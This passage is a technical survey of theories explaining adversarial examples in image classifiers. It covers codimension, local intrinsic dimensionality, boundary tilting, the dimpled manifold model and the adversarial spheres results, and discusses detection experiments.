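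This is because, in high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface, almost ε from the manifold. A training point can be within ε of a location there only if it is almost directly beneath that location.

The theorem doesn't show that a classifier makes errors in the uncovered part. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, often labels that part correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct a case, with two parallel flat surfaces, where the ball-based method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as nearest neighbours to guarantee the same robustness.

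They tested the effect of codimension with two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, one for each class, with 1,000 training points on each. They then added coordinates that are zero for every data point. These coordinates carry no information about the class, but networks became steadily easier to fool as more were added. Nearest neighbours correctly classified almost all the same attacked points.

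Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of the perturbations. The normal space at a point contains all the directions at right angles to the manifold. The table gives the share of FGSM perturbations within 10° of the normal space and the share expected for random directions, which follows from the geometry of a circle.

| Codimension | FGSM perturbations within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
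|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attack leaves the manifold clearly more often than chance, but at codimension 500 it does so slightly less often than chance. Almost every direction at that codimension leads off the manifold, so the high share isn't evidence that the attack favors such directions. This fits PixelDefend's result for random noise. In a space like that of images, nearly any small change that isn't designed to stay on the manifold will leave it, whether or not it fools a classifier.

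More dimensions don't always make a classifier easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplies the number of dimensions by about 50. A linear classifier needed perturbations about seven times as long, and the images, as vectors, were longer by the same factor, so the changes were just as visible. But when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues raised the resolution of one of their image collections from 64 to 400, the average squared change per pixel that an attack needed fell about 15-fold. The effect of codimension apparently depends on what a classifier does away from the data, which the geometry alone doesn't determine.

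### A rival description: local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, accept that adversarial examples have low probability and lie just off the data manifold. But they consider density a poor way to distinguish the region around an adversarial example from the region around a normal one. They propose measuring how quickly the number of data points grows with distance from a single input. Pope and colleagues later used the same growth rate to estimate the dimension of whole datasets.

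Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within a distance r of the input x. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of x is the limit of

r · F′(r) / F(r)

as r goes to zero. For data spread evenly over an m-dimensional surface through x, the LID is m. In practice, Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest data points:

LID ≈ −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / r_k)]

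With three neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the estimate is about 1.4; with distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1, it is about 9. A point surrounded by data has some neighbours that are much closer than others. A point off the manifold has no very close neighbours, so its nearest ones tend to be at similar distances, which makes the estimate high.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the weakness of density with one normal and one adversarial point. Both have 50 neighbours within a fixed distance, at a mean distance of 0.19. Both also have a kernel density estimate of 0.92, which sums a contribution from each nearby data point. But the estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one. The example shows that points with equal density can differ in local geometry, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real images.

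For real images, Ma and colleagues trained a detector on LID estimates and compared it with one based on kernel density. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial example above a random harmless input; guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, LID scored 98.9% against the Carlini-Wagner attack and kernel density scored 91.4%. Against FGSM, LID scored 82.4% and kernel density 64.9%. When they added the LID score at one layer to the Carlini-Wagner attack's objective, the attack still failed on at least 95.7% of images.

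These measurements describe input space less directly than the name suggests, because the detector computes distances between the activations in each layer of the network, not between pixels. In the CIFAR-10 network, LID only began to separate adversarial from normal images in the fully connected layers near the output. LID mostly describes where the network's internal representation of an image lies, and that representation can be unusual even when the image is not.

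The detector also performed poorly against stronger attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting that determines how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others, and Ma and colleagues had used the lowest. Athalye and colleagues found that LID fails to detect high-confidence examples even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. They report 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, though they note that Ma and colleagues didn't intend LID as a defence.

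Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested whether better training could fix the detector. They trained it on the same attack and confidence setting it would be tested on. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of Carlini-Wagner examples at the lowest confidence setting but only 40% at the highest. It caught just 43% of low-confidence examples from EAD, a related attack that also limits the sum of the absolute changes. Training on a mixture of confidence settings worked worse, and the detection rate was never more than 45%. On MNIST, high-confidence EAD examples made for a different network fooled the target about 98% of the time, and the detector caught 31% of them.

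Ma and colleagues' explanation of high LID suggests why attack confidence matters so much. They expect the neighbours of an adversarial example to come from more than one class manifold, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. An input close to the border between classes fits this description, and a low-confidence attack stops just past that border. A high-confidence attack pushes the network's representation further into the wrong class, where most neighbours probably belong to that class alone. If so, much of what LID detected was closeness to the decision boundary rather than distance from the data.

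## The boundary view: a decision surface that passes close to the data

Small random changes and small attacks both move photographs to regions of lower density, but usually only the attacks change the label. The boundary view attributes these errors to a decision boundary that passes very close to ordinary images. Tanay and Griffin developed this view in 2016 because they were unconvinced by the accepted explanation that neural networks are too linear.

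### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel of an image x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w · x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score to

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

Suppose the perturbation η may change each pixel by at most ε. The score rises most when η raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The increase is εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 1, that is about 8 for an MNIST image and about 1,500 for an ImageNet image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

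Tanay and Griffin reply that w · x also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation's effect relative to the score stays the same. They illustrate this with enlarged MNIST digits, which were no easier to fool. But their reply depends on new pixels repeating the information in the old ones. If the products of weight and pixel were independent and as often negative as positive, w · x would typically grow only like √n, and the original argument would hold.

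They also point out that linear classifiers fail differently from deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on 3s and 7s are easy to see and look roughly like the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, whereas those that fool a deep network on ImageNet are imperceptible and look like fine-grained noise.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested linearity directly. A ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so the paper counted how many regions a perturbation crosses. It found that FGSM perturbations, which are based on the linear explanation, cross more regions than random ones do, and concluded that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion seems a bit strong to me, since neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope, but the result does rule out the simplest version of the explanation,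 in which an image and its adversarial example share one linear region.

### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin's alternative compares a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The *deviation angle* is the angle between the weight vectors of the two classifiers. If the averages are a distance D apart and the boundary passes through the midpoint between them, its distance from each average is

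(D/2) · cos(deviation angle).

The boundary is as far as possible from both averages when the angle is zero, and it runs almost alongside the line joining them when the angle is near 90°.

*Boundary tilting* means rotating the boundary towards a direction in which the data vary little. This can bring the boundary very close to the data without changing many labels. In one of their examples, the data are Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the thin direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. If the variance in that direction were zero, no labels would change.

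For example, in two dimensions, suppose one class is at (1, 0), the other is at (−1, 0), and the weight vector is (cos θ, sin θ) with cos θ = 0.1, a deviation angle of about 84°. The scores are 0.1 and −0.1, so the classifier gets both points right, but the boundary is only 0.1 away from each. The nearest boundary point to (1, 0) is (0.99, −0.0995), and points just beyond it get the wrong label. To cause an error by moving along the horizontal axis, where the data lie, an attacker would have to go a distance of 1, to the midpoint between the classes.

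The error just past (0.99, −0.0995) is therefore both near the boundary and off the data. For small perturbations like this one, the boundary view complements the low-density view by giving a reason the classifier fails just off the data.

In real data, the second coordinate would vary slightly. If its standard deviation is 0.01, the boundary is ten standard deviations away and the classifier almost never errs on ordinary points. If it is 0.05, the classifier gets about 2% of them wrong. An accurate classifier's boundary can therefore tilt this far only in directions where the data vary little.

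### Three types, and what regularisation does

Tanay and Griffin sort adversarial examples by the classifier they affect:

- *Type 0* examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier itself.
- *Type 1* examples affect classifiers that deviate from it, but no further than the most accurate linear classifier does. Here the weakness may be the price of accuracy.
- *Type 2* examples affect classifiers that deviate further than that. Some other linear classifier is at least as accurate and harder to fool.

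They expected type 2 to come from overfitting, and tested this with support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to separate the classes by a wide gap. Regularisation allows a wider gap by letting some training images fall inside it or on the wrong side.

One test used their images that were half noise and half black or white, with 5% of them replaced by pure noise. With regularisation, the deviation angle was about 3°. Without it, the classifier fitted every training image, including the pure noise, and the angle rose to 87°. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations could then fool it, even though it was linear. On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation in seven steps raised the angle from 4° to 83°, and test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. The least regularised classifiers relied most on low-variance directions, though never on directions with no variance.

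Tanay and Griffin suggest that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also type 2, because they look similar, but they did not test this. They also found that regularisation no longer prevented type 2 examples once they rescaled the MNIST data. When they gave every direction equal variance and chose the regularisation that worked best, the angle reached 90° and a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter a label. When they instead rescaled each pixel separately, the angle was about 86°. Both classifiers made slightly fewer errors on test images than without rescaling, 1.5% for the first and 1.2% for the second. The second was therefore both more accurate and harder to fool, which fits the description of the first as type 2.

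### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

Random noise does not regularly cross the boundary, even though the boundary is so close. Lyu and colleagues gave the reason: in n dimensions, only about 1/√n of the noise's length points towards the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proved that, for sufficiently flat boundaries, random noise has to be about √n times as long as an attack to change the label, and √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

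Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, give a bound for a flat boundary at distance ε from an image. If noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ around the image, then

P(the label changes) ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 images and noise up to five times the distance to the boundary, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. At ten times, it is about 10⁻⁷.

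They also tested it on real networks. For each image that an attack could make a network misclassify, they sampled 2,000 random perturbations at each noise level and checked whether any changed the predicted label. They split the smaller datasets into two-class problems. The table gives the median result on test images.

| Dataset | Images an attack can fool | Of these, fooled by noise up to 5 times the attack | Up to 10 times |
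|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | not tested | 2.5% |

Noise is much less effective than an attack, but far more effective than the bound allows. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 noise samples at ten times the attack's size should fool the classifier on at most one image in 5,000, but they fooled it on 41%. Either the attacks often missed a closer part of the boundary, or the boundary isn't flat at these distances.

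Sutton and colleagues use a simple model to show how a classifier can be accurate with a boundary this close. Each class is a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 0.1 apart, and a flat boundary lies halfway between them. In three dimensions, the balls overlap almost completely and the classifier is nearly useless. In 3,072 dimensions, it correctly classifies at least 98.9% of points drawn uniformly from the balls, because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to any flat slice through its centre. Most of these points are about 0.05 from the boundary.

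In this model, a step of 0.1 can move any point of one ball to a point of the other, so the classes are close together, unlike photographs of cats and airplanes. The model explains how noise can miss a nearby boundary, but not why the boundary is near photographs.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training pulls the boundary towards the data. They say that if images were points on a flat sheet in the middle of a three-dimensional box, with cats and dogs mixed across it, the boundary would resemble a second sheet lying almost on top of the first, rather than the vertical wall one might expect. Shallow dimples in this second sheet would take it below the cats and above the dogs.

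In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. The boundary first moves quickly towards the image manifold, because training pushes it towards images it misclassifies. It then slowly forms dimples around groups of training images. The dimples can stay shallow if the network's scores change steeply at right angles to the manifold, and this steepness means that a tiny step off the manifold crosses the boundary. Such a step has little to do with how, say, cats differ from dogs, so it looks like noise.

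Plots of trained networks in two and three dimensions show both phases. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, so the boundary didn't have far to move.

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Changing each number in the code slightly shows which directions in pixel space run along the learned manifold. They then ran a standard multi-step attack once freely, once only along these directions, and once only at right angles to them. The last column of the table gives √(n/k), which they use as the expected ratio between the length of a random vector and that of its part along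 the manifold. *Robustness of classifiers* predicts that an attack must grow by the same factor if it can use only k *random* directions out of n.

| Dataset | k of n | Free attack | Off the manifold | Along the manifold | Along ÷ free | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

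Attacks that leave the manifold need almost no extra perturbation, while attacks that stay on it must be several times larger. But restricting an attack to random directions would increase its size by a similar amount. On MNIST and ImageNet, the manifold directions were more useful to the attacker than random ones. Shamir and colleagues report the same pattern for the direction of unrestricted attacks, and suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can solve it. These results support the claim that attacks mostly leave the manifold, but high codimension alone would produce most of the effect, and only CIFAR-10 gives any sign that networks are especially sensitive in off-manifold directions.

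The autoencoder is also only a rough guide to the manifold. Its reconstructions were on average a distance of 2.1 from the original on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on ImageNet, so the images were much further from the learned manifold than the attacks moved them. Its directions are still meaningful, since attacks along the manifold changed the smaller images in ways that made visual sense, such as shortening a plane's wings and recolouring it to look like a bird.

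### Support from theory, and criticism

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved part of the boundary view for the simple case of data on a linear subspace, with ℓ of the d input directions perpendicular to it. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector by a combination of training inputs. These inputs have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the weights in those directions keep their random initial values.

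The network therefore stays sensitive to directions that carry no information. If k of its m neurons are active at a data point, then with high probability the gradient off the subspace has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

With half the neurons active and 90% of directions leading off the data, this is about 0.47 for any d. The length of a typical image vector grows like √d, so the change needed to alter the label becomes small relative to the image vector as d increases. A steep gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, but a second theorem proves that one exists if the off-data directions sufficiently outnumber the neurons. It also shows that the same direction works for every data point.

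The proof suggests smaller starting weights, or a penalty that shrinks all weights during training, as remedies. On MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights made a three-layer network harder to fool with perturbations that leave the data's subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks within it. This is better evidence for off-manifold weakness than the autoencoder test, because the subspace is known exactly.

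The theorem is weaker evidence for the dimpled manifold model's account of training, because nothing in it pulls the boundary towards the data or makes the gradients steeper. Training just never removes the effects of the random initialization. Salvatore and colleagues raise a related doubt. They found wrong-class regions almost as close to noise as to photographs, and a boundary that passes close to nearly everything will be near the data even if it doesn't cling to it.

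Transfer between networks is another difficulty. If the harmful direction comes from one network's random starting weights, it shouldn't fool a network with different ones. Shu, Xi and Kamhoua, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their starting weights. They marked out boxes of similar images around adversarial versions of a handwritten 1 and drew 1,000 samples from each box. Samples from one box fooled the attacked network 92% of the time but never fooled the other nine. Samples from another box fooled all ten networks at least 48% of the time, which random starting weights can't easily explain. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as their main open problem.

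Shu and colleagues conclude that the boundary is "highly fractured", with thin regions of errors around every clean image, rather than smooth with shallow dents. Their samples don't establish this, because smooth boundaries in slightly different places could give the same results.

Another critic, Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers, disagreed with the model itself in a 2021 video listed on Let's Play Index and proposed a "stretchy feature model" instead. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) found that feature attributions, which use a network's gradients to show which pixels matter, align with the data manifold significantly better than random directions do. This is evidence against the gradients being strictly perpendicular to the manifold, but a direction can align better than chance and still point mostly off it.

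### What is left of the boundary view

Garbage images are a problem for any claim that *all* adversarial examples lie near the boundary, because when input size is unlimited, some confident errors are arbitrarily far from it. Tilting and dimpling were meant to explain only small perturbations.

For those examples, closeness to the boundary follows from the definition, so the claim risks being empty. The view has content only if it means that the classifier's boundary runs much closer to the data than good classification requires, in directions where the data hardly vary. This could have been false, since on Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images the regularised boundary stayed as far from both classes as possible. The claim also implies which changes to training should help, and regularisation and smaller starting weights did help in the simple cases where those directions were known. The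 evidence is much less direct for deep networks on photographs.

Even if the claim is right, it doesn't determine the density at an error. In a Gaussian direction, log density falls by 50 nats between the centre and a boundary ten standard deviations away. But for an error rate of 0.1%, the boundary only has to be about three standard deviations away, where the fall is about 5 nats. That is well within the normal variation between data points in high dimensions.

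## The high-density view: errors on two concentric spheres

In the Gaussian example, an error still lies at a slightly lower density than a typical data point. Gilmer and colleagues removed this difference by using two concentric spheres, in work they first presented as *Adversarial Spheres*.

### What "high density" means on a sphere

A point's norm, or distance from the origin, is 1 on the inner sphere and 1.3 on the outer one. A point is equally likely to come from either sphere. To draw a point, Gilmer and colleagues take one random number from a normal distribution for each dimension, divide the resulting vector by its length, and, for the outer sphere, multiply it by 1.3. Most of their experiments use 500 dimensions.

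Because the density is uniform over each sphere, "high density" can only mean "inside the support". A random data point is equally likely to come from either sphere, but the outer one has about 10⁵⁷ times the surface area (1.3⁴⁹⁹), so its density per unit of area is lower by the same factor.

Unlike photographs, all points on the two spheres have a known correct label, and a perfect classifier exists. In *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, Głuch and Urbanke (2019) point out that comparing the norm with 1.15 classifies every data point correctly, even after any perturbation shorter than 0.15. No classifier can withstand larger perturbations at every data point, because 0.15 is half the gap between the spheres.

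### A search that stays on the sphere

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million distinct points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors, so the error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

An ordinary attack can move a point off its sphere, so the experiment uses one that keeps it there. The attack takes a step of 0.01 in the direction that most increases the network's loss, rescales the point to its original norm, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. Because the rescaling restores the norm after every step, the point keeps its true class however far it moves.

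The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The distance of 0.18 is less impressive given that the spheres are 0.3 apart. Moving an inner point straight outwards by slightly more than 0.15 takes it across even the perfect boundary. But unlike the point found by the search, which the network misclassifies, the moved point is on neither sphere, so it has no true class and can't count as an error.

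Two-dimensional slices through the centre show why random testing missed these errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary is close to the ideal circle between the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues ran the attack for all 1,000 steps to find the worst directions. In a slice containing one of them, the boundary bulges so far outwards that the network confidently assigns some points of norm 2 to the inner sphere. In a slice containing two such directions at right angles, the network misclassifies the entire circle of the outer sphere. Random points hardly ever come close to that circle, because the part of a random vector that lies in any given plane is only about 6% as long as the vector.

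The effect depends on the dimension. With two dimensions and only 100 training points, the same kind of network made no errors on the data. Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks in 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10, and searched for errors from 100 random points each time. Below 100 dimensions, the networks eventually became good enough that the search found no errors. At 100 dimensions it still found errors, but they were about 0.7 away from the starting points. A failed search doesn't prove that there are no errors, so they may also exist in fewer than 100 dimensions.

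### How wrong coefficients give right answers

To find out whether the ReLU network's design was to blame, Gilmer and colleagues tried a simpler network that suits the problem better. This *quadratic network* has one hidden layer, squares each hidden value and adds up the squares. After a suitable rotation of the input x into z, its score is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² − 1,

and it assigns the input to the inner sphere if the score is negative. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid that extends a distance of 1/√αᵢ along axis i. It separates the spheres perfectly only if all of these distances are between 1 and R = 1.3, which means that every αᵢ must be between 1/R², about 0.59, and 1. If one coefficient is above 1, the inner sphere sticks out of the ellipsoid along that axis. If one is below 0.59, the ellipsoid sticks out of the outer sphere.

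With an unlimited supply of new training points, the quadratic network learned a perfect boundary, with all 500 coefficients in the right range. With a training set of one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of the 500 coefficients were wrong. Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. (Those are the figures in the main text. A figure caption gives 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.)

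A network can be this accurate with so many wrong coefficients because its output at a typical point depends mainly on their average. On the inner sphere, the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so the sum of αᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the coefficients. For a random point in many dimensions, this weighted average is close to the plain average. The network therefore classifies typical inner points correctly if the average coefficient is below 1, and typical outer points correctly if it is above 0.59, even when individual coefficients are well outside this range.

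The appendix turns this into an estimate of the error rate. Let m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². Then

P(error on the inner sphere) ≈ Φ(m/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Suppose 250 coefficients are 0.4 and the other 250 are 1.2. All 500 are wrong, but their average is 0.8. Here m is −100 and s is about 14, so the normal approximation gives an error rate of about 10⁻¹². The approximation is rough this far from the mean, and the exact rate is about 10⁻¹⁷. Random testing could not feasibly find an error. But a typical inner point has half of its squared length in the directions with coefficient 1.2, and the network misclassifies it once that share exceeds three quarters. Rotating the point by 15°, which moves it by 0.26, is enough to reach that threshold.

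Training can even create such errors where there were none. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network at a perfect solution, where it gave inner points a 0.16% probability of being outer and outer points a 99.94% probability. The network made no mistakes, but training could still lower its average loss by making it more confident about typical points. The average loss on test data fell, while the loss at the worst points rose quickly. After 1,000 training steps, the search could find errors.

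A classifier can also be very accurate while ignoring many of the coordinates. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that in 2,000 dimensions it could ignore 62% of them with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Their formula actually gives about 10⁻¹⁰, but both rates are far too low to measure. They also trained a quadratic network in 2,000 dimensions with only 1,000 hidden units, so at least half of its coefficients had to be zero and it could not be perfect. Its estimated error rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

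*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how to attack such a classifier without leaving the spheres. Starting from an outer point, the attacker shrinks the coordinates the classifier uses until the prediction becomes "inner", and enlarges the ignored ones to keep the norm at 1.3. For a classifier that ignores 62% of 2,000 coordinates, this moves a typical outer point by only about 0.13. The opposite attack enlarges only the ignored coordinates until an inner point reaches the outer sphere, which changes the point's true class without changing the prediction.

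### Why even rare errors are close

These examples show that a small error set can be close to most of the data. Theorem 5.1 of Gilmer and colleagues shows that on a high-dimensional sphere it has to be, for any classifier. Let p be the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, with p at least 0.5, so that the error set E has probability μ(E) = 1 − p. The average distance d(E) from a random inner point to the nearest error is then at most of the order of

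Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The proof uses an older geometric result, called an isoperimetric inequality, to show that errors of a given total probability are farthest from the other points when they form a *spherical cap*. This is the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, like the region around the North Pole above some latitude. Any other arrangement, such as scattering the errors, brings them closer to a typical point.

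It remains to find how far away the cap is. Let x₁ be a point's height towards the pole. For a random point in n dimensions, x₁ is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all points are close to the equator. A cap that contains a share μ of the sphere must therefore start at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Since a typical point has a height close to zero, this is also roughly its distance from the cap. (The proof sketch includes an extra factor of √2. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plot leaves it out, and their simulated caps agree with the curve.)

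The table gives this distance for several error rates.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.064 |

In 500 dimensions, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error, from about 0.10 to 0.21. The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, such as the perfect quadratic network.

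Gilmer and colleagues compared the limit with 60 trained networks. They used the quadratic network, the two-layer ReLU network and an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters, each with five training-set sizes and four random starts. At various stages of training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the distance to the nearest error from 100 searches. All three designs came close to the limit. A few networks seemed to exceed it, which can happen because the search doesn't always find the nearest error.

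This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors near the data come from an unusually bad boundary. These networks' errors were about as far from the data as their error rates allowed. But the comparison only covers networks with a measurable error rate. The network with errors at 0.18 was too accurate to include, since it made no errors on 10 million test points from the inner sphere. A cap at that distance would contain about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere, so it would have caused nearly 300 errors in that test. With an error rate that low, the average distance could have been at least 0.22, so geometry doesn't fully explain why that network's errors were as close as 0.18.

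### Two conclusions, and how far they go

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, for this dataset, the only way to make a classifier significantly more robust is to reduce its error rate. This follows from the theorem if the classifier is already close to the limit, as theirs were. A classifier well below the limit could still become more robust by rearranging its errors.

The error rate has to fall exponentially with the dimension to keep the limit from shrinking. If μ is e^(−cn) for some constant c, then Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is roughly √(2cn), and the limit stays near √(2c).

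Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that adversarial examples on the spheres are not a special kind of error. Most errors are close to correctly classified points, so most are adversarial examples for some data point. They infer that there is no hope of finding a characteristic that reveals tampering.

If the errors form a cap containing 1% of the sphere in 500 dimensions, a random error is on average about 0.015 from the edge of the cap, and no other shape of the same size gives a larger average. A typical test error is therefore much closer to the nearest correctly classified point than a typical correctly classified point is to the nearest error.

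The claim about tampering holds if it is only about density, but points of equal density can still differ in other ways. In the example with coefficients of 0.4 and 1.2, an error on the inner sphere has at least three quarters of its squared length in 250 particular directions. For a random point, that share averages one half, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so even a share of three quarters is nearly eight standard deviations above average. Someone who knew which directions to check could easily detect such an error. Naturally occurring errors would have equally unusual shares, but a network this accurate practically never makes them.

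Gilmer and colleagues present the spheres as a counterexample to earlier explanations, including the idea that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. The spheres rule out that idea as a general claim, but they don't show how common on-manifold errors are in other datasets. Gilmer and colleagues also compared the spheres with MNIST and found that MNIST's geometry allows much more robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

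### Errors found without a search

Later work found errors on the spheres without any attack. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) studied why neural networks do well on new data. Many theoretical guarantees rely on *uniform convergence*, which requires that, for nearly every possible training set, all the classifiers that training might produce have an error on that set close to their true error rate. They looked for datasets that break this condition.

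The LessWrong post *the other paper that killed deep learning theory* describes an experiment with two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The researchers trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, and its error rate on new points fell as they added training data. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these points. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point far enough to include the nearby part of the other sphere.

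As a set, the moved points have the same distribution as new random data, so no test based on density or any other property of the inputs could tell them from an ordinary sample. They are unusual only in relation to this network, because each is 0.1 away from one of its training points. They are a stronger example of errors among ordinary data than the points found by attack, which can be unusual in the directions that the network gets wrong.

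However, the errors seem to depend on the network's output bias, the constant it adds to its final score. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) traces them to a small output bias. With no biases in any layer, a ReLU network's score scales in proportion to the input's norm, so moving a point straight outwards can never change the score's sign. With a small output bias, the sign still barely depends on the norm, which is all that distinguishes the classes. A larger bias or more training data removes the effect. The paper cautions that its results do not carry over directly to other datasets.

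### Methods that solve the spheres

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) show in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* that the problem is much easier for methods that use its geometry. They use the fact that, in high dimensions, the distance between two random points depends almost entirely on which spheres the points are on. Two points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere 1.84, and one from each 1.64.

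Their method links all pairs of points closer than about 1.49. In high enough dimensions, the inner points then form one fully connected group and the outer points have no links. The method assigns a new point to the inner sphere if it links to this group. It is called "spectral" because it finds this structure from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links. Garg and colleagues prove that perturbations of up to 0.0375 leave the result unchanged, except for a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. By Theorem 5.1, robustness in high dimensions requires this kind of exponential fall in the error rate.

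The nearest-neighbour classifier did well on the circles of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, but it fails on these spheres. An outer point is typically closer to inner points than to other outer points, so the classifier assigns most outer points to the wrong class.

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tested whether a model could recognise when it was unsure. They used logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which can learn the same ellipsoids as the quadratic network if the ellipsoids' axes line up with the coordinate axes. With 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions, the model's error rate on new points was below 1 in 100,000, but a search on the spheres found errors that it made with over 99% confidence. Penalising large weights had worked in Tanay and Griffin's examples, but it didn't help here because the classes are perfectly separable, so the correct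 solution has large weights.

A Bayesian model averages the predictions of many weight settings that fit the data, counting the more probable settings more heavily. If the predictions for an input differ, the average is uncertain. Bekasov and Murray drew 1,000 settings with MCMC, an accurate but slow sampling method. For comparison, they trained 1,000 models on random resamples of the training data (bootstrapping). The last column shows the results of testing the points found by the search on a second set of models produced in the same way.

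| Method | Average confidence in the right class, new points | Highest confidence in the wrong class found by search | Same points, second set of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, large weights penalised | 100% | 99.9% | not tested |
| Bootstrap | 100% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| MCMC | 97.6% | 55.8% | 20.5% |
| MCMC, weights assumed similar | 100% | 34.1% | 30.1% |

The bootstrap models shared the same errors, so averaging them barely helped. The MCMC average was close to undecided at its worst point, but it was also somewhat less confident on ordinary points. The last model also assumed that all the weights were close to some common value, which is true of a sphere. It was the only model that was both fully confident on ordinary points and free of errors that the search could find. Gal and Smith's proposal develops the same two ideas, uncertainty and built-in symmetry.

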